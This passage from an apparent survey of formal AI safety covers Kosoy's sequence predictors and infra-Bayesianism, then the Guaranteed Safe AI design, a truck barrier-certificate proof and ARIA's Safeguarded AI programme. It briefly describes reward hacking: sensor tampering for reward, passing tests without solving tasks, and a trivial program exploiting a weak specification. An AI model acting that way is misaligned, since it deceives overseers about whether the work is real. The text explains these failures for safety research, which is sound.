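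The first clearly efficient algorithms for a rich class came in 2026, but they only predict sequences. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) builds a predictor on LZ77, a compression method from the 1970s. LZ77 cuts a sequence into pieces, each either a new symbol or the longest stretch that also starts earlier in the sequence. In "banana", the pieces are b, a, n and ana, because "ana" also starts at the second letter.

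To predict the next symbol, the algorithm finds all earlier places where the current piece occurs. Each place votes for the symbol that followed it there, and the most popular symbol wins. After "banana", the only earlier "ana" is followed by n, so the prediction is n. When the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the places voted wrongly and lose their vote. If 1,000 places match at the start, there can be at most nine further mistakes before a new piece begins. For a sequence of n symbols and m pieces, the total is therefore at most

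m × (1 + log2 n)

This method works well on the Fibonacci word, which starts from 0 and 01. Each further stage joins the previous two, which gives 010, then 01001, then 01001010. The word's first million symbols consist of only 29 pieces, so the algorithm makes at most about 600 mistakes. The algorithm stores only the list of pieces and works directly on this compressed form, in time polynomial in the list's size.

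This does not contradict Legg's theorem. A short program can print a sequence of zeros and ones on which this predictor is always wrong. But if the predictor makes a million mistakes in a million symbols, the bound implies that the sequence has more than 47,000 pieces. The sequence is therefore complicated by Kosoy's measure, even though a short program can print it. The same is true of pseudorandom sequences, if one-way functions exist. Her method is efficient because it uses a narrower definition of simplicity.

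For a million symbols, the bound is informative only if the pieces average more than about 21 symbols, since otherwise it allows more than a million mistakes. Ordinary prose seldom repeats passages that long word for word. The algorithm may still predict some of the prose correctly, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee of how much.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) covers sequences with other kinds of regularity. In the sequence 0110100110010110…, each symbol is 0 if its position, counting from zero, has an even number of 1s in binary, and 1 if it has an odd number. A machine with two states can compute any symbol by reading the binary digits of its position. The paper gives an efficient predictor for sequences that small machines can compute in this way, reading the digits from last to first. A second algorithm covers a larger class, in which regularly spaced symbols,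 such as every third one, repeat an earlier pattern. It runs in polynomial time and makes few mistakes, but Kosoy found no useful limit on its memory use.

Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction III*, reduces the time and memory needed by narrowing the class of sequences. Each sequence is built by interleaving shorter ones, as "abc" and "xyz" combine into "axbycz", with restrictions on how many can be interleaved at each stage. For highly structured sequences of this kind, running time grows only slightly faster than the sequence's length, and memory use grows far more slowly than the length. Kosoy leaves open whether efficiency always requires a less rich class or whether better techniques would remove that limitation.

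All three papers assume that the sequence contains no randomness. Their efficient algorithms make predictions but take no actions, so they face no traps and receive no rewards. Kosoy sees no obstacle in principle to extending the method to random processes and then to agents, and says she has concrete leads. So far, the guarantees for agents in rich environments do not limit computing time.

### Objections and replies

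David Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy, found in *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) that the theory's general guarantees are weak. In the copying example, if the bits from the complicated process all turn out to be 1, a good learner could predict every bit. The guarantee for that hypothesis is still only 0.75 points per bit, because it compares the agent with the worst case rather than with what actually happened.

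The theory does allow a stronger guarantee if the agent also has a hypothesis that the other bits are always 1. That hypothesis has a value of 1, and the regret bound applies to every true hypothesis. Kosoy argues that infra-Bayesian hypotheses can express a very wide range of desirable guarantees. But the agent needs more experience and more computing power to learn a larger class, so strengthening the general guarantee again depends on finding a prior that is rich but takes little computation to use.

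Another concern is that an agent that prepares for the worst case may refuse a good opportunity because of a remote possibility. Kosoy notes that the worst-case rule is equivalent to ordinary expected-reward maximisation in a game against an adversary. She has also conjectured that it is the only rule that satisfies a few natural axioms, and says a proof would largely answer the concern. As evidence for the approach, she cites problems she doesn't know how to treat with its rivals, such as environments that react to predictions of the agent's actions.

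Goals pose a further difficulty, because a regret bound shows only that an agent becomes good at earning its reward, which may be a poor measure of what people want. An agent rewarded for normal blood-sugar readings could earn a high reward by tampering with the sensor. AIXI has this problem too, because its reward is part of what it observes. Kosoy's tentative solution, physicalist superimitation, is an AI that infers its user's values and acts on them. It relies on a version of infra-Bayesianism in which the agent's goals concern which computations the universe runs.

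Agents in that version originally could not place negative value on running a computation. If a user wanted to prevent a computer from simulating a suffering person, the AI would have ignored the wish. Kosoy called this by far the biggest issue with the framework and has since proposed a solution.

Kosoy considers the gap between theory and practical algorithms the most serious criticism of the programme, and offers the work on sequences as a first step towards closing it. She also suggests that her measures of complexity might describe what deep learning can easily learn. Researchers could test this by training networks on sequences with known complexity and checking whether the measures predict how many mistakes the networks make.

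## Guaranteed safe AI, with world models and checkable proofs

Kosoy's theorems concern how an agent learns. Another group of researchers would accept an agent built in any way, provided someone can prove that its actions are safe in a mathematical model of its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named this family of approaches. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark are among its 17 authors.

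### Model, specification and verifier

The design has three components. A world model predicts what happens when the AI acts, and a specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or proves a bound on the probability that it fails.

Tools that verify neural networks check how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, such as how insulin doses relate to sensor readings. But harm usually depends on what an output does to the world. Whether a dose is dangerous depends on how the patient's body responds, so a proof that the patient stays safe needs a model of the patient.

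Formally, a world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The probabilities express quantifiable uncertainty, and the model returns a set of distributions to represent uncertainty that can't be quantified, as in Kosoy's infra-Bayesian hypotheses. The specification ψ gives every policy π a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is hurt. The verifier computes or bounds this score, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

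Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Ordinary testing and automated attacks rank lower because they set no limit on what they may have missed.

Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so the design can leave the search to an untrusted AI. The checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the untrusted AI only a theorem prover and texts on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world.

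This gap is useful only if a proof of manageable length exists. Such a proof probably doesn't exist for arbitrary neural networks, since safety claims tend to be coNP questions. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, replied in a 2024 online discussion that nobody has to verify the complex network itself. He said the AI should instead write a program or simple controller for the task and a proof that it is safe. If the AI can't do this, he said, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

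### A truck that has to stop in time

Suppose a neural network drives a mining truck towards a rock wall. The truck is d metres from the wall and moves at v metres per second. Its top speed is 10 metres per second, and it can accelerate by at most 1 metre per second each second. Full braking slows it by b metres per second each second, where b is between 2 and 3 depending on the load and the road. These facts are the world model. The specification is that the truck never hits the wall.

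Checking that d is above zero would not be enough. A truck moving at full speed one metre from the wall passes this check and then crashes. With the weakest brakes it needs v²/4 metres to stop, or 25 metres from full speed. So let

B(d, v) = d − v²/4

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. A small supervisor program reads d and v every hundredth of a second and applies full braking whenever B is below 0.5. At all other times the network may drive as it likes. The proof has four steps:

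1. The truck starts far enough away. If it is parked 100 metres from the wall, B is 100.
2. As long as B is at least 0, d is at least v²/4, so the truck has not hit the wall.
3. Under full braking, B changes at a rate of v × (b/2 − 1). Since b is at least 2, this is never negative, so B cannot fall while the brakes are on.
4. Between two readings the network might accelerate. B then falls by at most 10 + 10/2 = 15 metres per second, or 0.15 metres in a hundredth of a second. B therefore never drops below 0.35.

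A function like B is called a barrier certificate. Once somebody has thought of one, anyone can check it. The central inequality here is v × (b/2 − 1) ≥ 0 for every speed from 0 to 10 and every b from 2 to 3. The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so a developer could replace the network without redoing the proof.

The formula for stopping distance directly gives the certificate for the truck, but perhaps nobody could write one by hand for a power grid under neural control. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann proposes training neural networks to produce certificates while keeping the checker small and trusted.

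### The cost of covering every state

The checker must confirm the inequality at infinitely many states. It could test a grid of points and cover the states between them using a known limit on how quickly the expression changes. With 100 values for each variable, the truck's distance and speed require 10,000 points. A drone has 12 variables (its position, its orientation and how fast each is changing), so its grid would have 10^24 points. At a billion points per second, testing them all would take about 32 million years.

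Branch and bound can rule out large regions at once, but it still takes exponential time in the worst case. If the certificate is itself a ReLU network, checking it is NP-hard, like verifying any other network.

Algebra sometimes takes much less computation. Suppose the checker must confirm that x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative. This expression equals (x − y)² + y², and a sum of squares cannot be negative. Finding the squares takes a search, but the checker only has to multiply them out. For expressions of degree four in n variables, the search fills in a square table with (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 rows. That is 6 rows for two variables, 91 for twelve and 5,151 for a hundred.

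The growth is polynomial, but the largest of these tables already has about 13 million independent entries. The method can also fail to find a proof for a safe system, because some expressions that are never negative cannot be written as sums of squares.

Another way to save work is to split the system into components and prove something about each. The brake manufacturer might prove that b is at least 2, and the sensor manufacturer that the distance reading is never off by more than a metre. The truck's supervisor would then subtract a metre from each reading. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that some components have no formal specification. For example, nobody can state exactly what it means for a camera system to recognise a pedestrian correctly, so the proof can't rely on a specification for that component.

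### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt described here to build such systems is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 paper, and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, who later succeeded him, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

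The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams would develop quantitative guarantees for applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes one project in the programme, on pharmaceutical supply chains. The project team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes, and is working with companies to build and test AI tools based on those models.

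The programme has changed direction twice. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned effort to train specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for it into software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

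ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI, which made sense only if developers might keep the most dangerous models closed. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Ammann also wrote in a May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme focuses on making society more resilient.

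By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, written from ARIA's side, says teams will work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their goals. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team in a further round.

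ARIA's call for proposals explains that proofs suit this field because a defender has to secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one sufficient chain of weaknesses. A proof can cover every entry point within the part of the system it models.

Software is also the easiest field to build a world model for. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does, and nothing comparable exists for a patient or an economy. If the eight projects succeed, they will show that AI makes proofs much easier to produce, but they will provide little evidence about whether anybody can model the physical and social settings that the original plan was meant to cover.

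### How well AI systems write proofs

Proofs about software have taken a huge amount of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, behaves as specified. The core has 8,700 lines of C code. The proof has about 200,000 lines, and developing it and its supporting tools took roughly 20 person-years. The US defence research agency DARPA later put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter, and Ammann reports that they withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers.

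AI systems have become much better at formal mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems with proofs in Lean, and some took days. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Thomas Hubert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the system.

The evidence on software is less direct. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But the model produced working code without a proof that it was correct. At seL4's ratio of about 23 lines of proof per line of code, verifying the toolkit would take about 370,000 lines of proof. ARIA's eight projects are supposed to find out whether AI can produce proofs on this scale for software that companies rely on.

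Proof checkers may also improve the AI systems that use them. A model trained on test cases can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case.

The model can still exploit a weak specification. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and its proof is trivial. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the proofs, trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that help people review these by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

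A capable AI could probably find the truck's barrier function in seconds, and Lean could confirm the inequality. But someone still has to test a loaded truck to establish that its brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second each second.

### Replacing the network with a program

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a more radical use of proofs. A neural network would first learn a task. Automated tools would then extract the learned algorithm and rewrite it as ordinary code, which the developer would verify and deploy in place of the network.

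In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. A network learned to add numbers, and an automated method turned what it had learned into a Python program. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data.

Binary addition shows why such a proof is possible. A program can add two binary numbers from right to left while storing only whether to carry a 1. After n digits, the number written so far plus 2^n times the carry equals the sum of the parts already read. This is true before the first digit, and each step keeps it true, so it holds for numbers of any length, whereas testing the network could confirm only the lengths tried.

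In a larger test from 2024, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks and extracted correct programs for 32 of them. Programmers already know how to write short programs for tasks like these. To replace a language model, an extracted program would have to match the model's answers on many subjects for which nobody has written an adequate program. The extraction would also have to remain feasible for networks with billions of weights. If Byrnes is right about the many exceptions to "tyres are black", the program would be enormous.

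It may be easier to write a program for the world model than for the decision-making, which can be left to a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, where the rules are much simpler than any program that plays well. They suggest that language models could write the world models as probabilistic programs, which people could read and correct. They expect the main difficulty to be making the world models accurate enough.

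WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, takes a similar approach. A language model writes a Python program that predicts the effect of each action, and revises the program when a prediction fails. WorldCoder learned the rules of box-pushing puzzles and simulated household tasks from far less experience than standard deep reinforcement learning needs.

But these worlds were already computer programs, and WorldCoder received descriptions of the objects in them instead of camera images, so a short, accurate program was certain to exist. A readable program that models traffic on a public road would have to predict it about as well as a neural network trained on the same recordings, and nobody knows how long that program would be.

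Thane Ruthenis's 2025 research agenda aims to build a world model that people can read and that is separate from any agent. He hopes to derive it from a mathematical theory of how the world divides into levels of abstraction. The agenda is a plan for theoretical work, so one cannot yet compare the model's computing requirements or accuracy with those of a trained network. Legg's theorem would also apply to the model, since a program that predicts a complicated world has to contain a great deal of information.

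Human behaviour is especially hard to capture in an interpretable model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write one that is also highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

### Can anyone write the world model?

The most serious objection to this approach is that nobody can model the relevant parts of the world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, a system that verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit for any DNA sequence a customer orders. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists still don't know what much of our genetic material does. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated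 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest possible living cells. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can take years to do damage.

Omohundro replies that a proof does not need a simulation. His example is a weight on a spring, whose total energy

½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant, where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. If someone pulls the weight out by half a metre and lets go, it can never move further out than that, however long it swings. The truck's barrier function works in a similar way. This is a good answer for machines, because engineers can choose parts that obey simple laws. Nobody knows of a comparable quantity that limits what a new virus can do to a person.

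The same paper also proposes something much more modest, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The proof requires hardly any biology, because the machine compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and the verifier only has to confirm that no order can bypass the comparison. But the proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

When a model cannot be precise about people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the cautious approach of representing them by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If somebody might step out five metres in front of the truck, no controller can prevent an accident at full speed, because the truck needs 25 metres to stop. The designer has to assume that nobody will do this, or keep the truck below about 4.5 metres per second (16 kilometres per hour) wherever a person might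 appear. The truck has to go slower when the designer knows less about people's behaviour.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks that restricting AI to formally verified tools would be uncompetitive for this sort of reason. Tegmark's answer is to legally ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. They therefore disagree partly about what governments will do, and ARIA's retreat from the gatekeeper plan suggests that Hatfield-Dodds has the better forecast for now.

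Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate models of the world were possible. This argument is not enough, because a verifier has to cover every plan it might approve, while an attacker has to predict the results of only one. The attacker's model may also be a neural network that nobody can read.

Even perfect knowledge of physical laws would leave the starting conditions unknown. In 2024 researchers at Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. They would infer such facts from data and allow for uncertainty. The guarantee then depends on the prior and on which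 theories the system considers, as it does for the Bayesian guardrail.

Small doubts about the model add up over time. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps supports only about 37% confidence that the system will stay safe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a short period and verifying it again before each extension.

Another objection is that proofs about software hold only if the hardware works as expected. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents. Attackers have used this to steal cryptographic keys from systems whose software was supposed to protect them. Omohundro would extend the proof to the hardware with an electrical model of the memory, then have AI rewrite programs so that they never access memory in the patterns that cause these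 changes.

Each such extension relies on assumptions about the layer below. Omohundro notes that an engineer's calculations for a steel beam can fail if an adversary interferes with how the beam is made. The user also needs evidence that the actual machine is the one the proof describes. Hardware that erases its secret keys when someone opens it would help, but Ammann still lists this as a problem for further research.

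The truck shows how a correct proof can fail in practice. On an icy road, its brakes might slow it by only 1 metre per second each second. The supervisor would start braking about 25 metres from the wall, as designed, but the truck would hit the wall at about 7 metres per second.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a backup when observations contradict the model. In this case the first contradiction would come when the truck was already braking too late. The truck could avoid this by testing its brakes at low speed before every trip. It is much harder to think of an equivalent test for a model of how millions of people will respond to an AI's advice.
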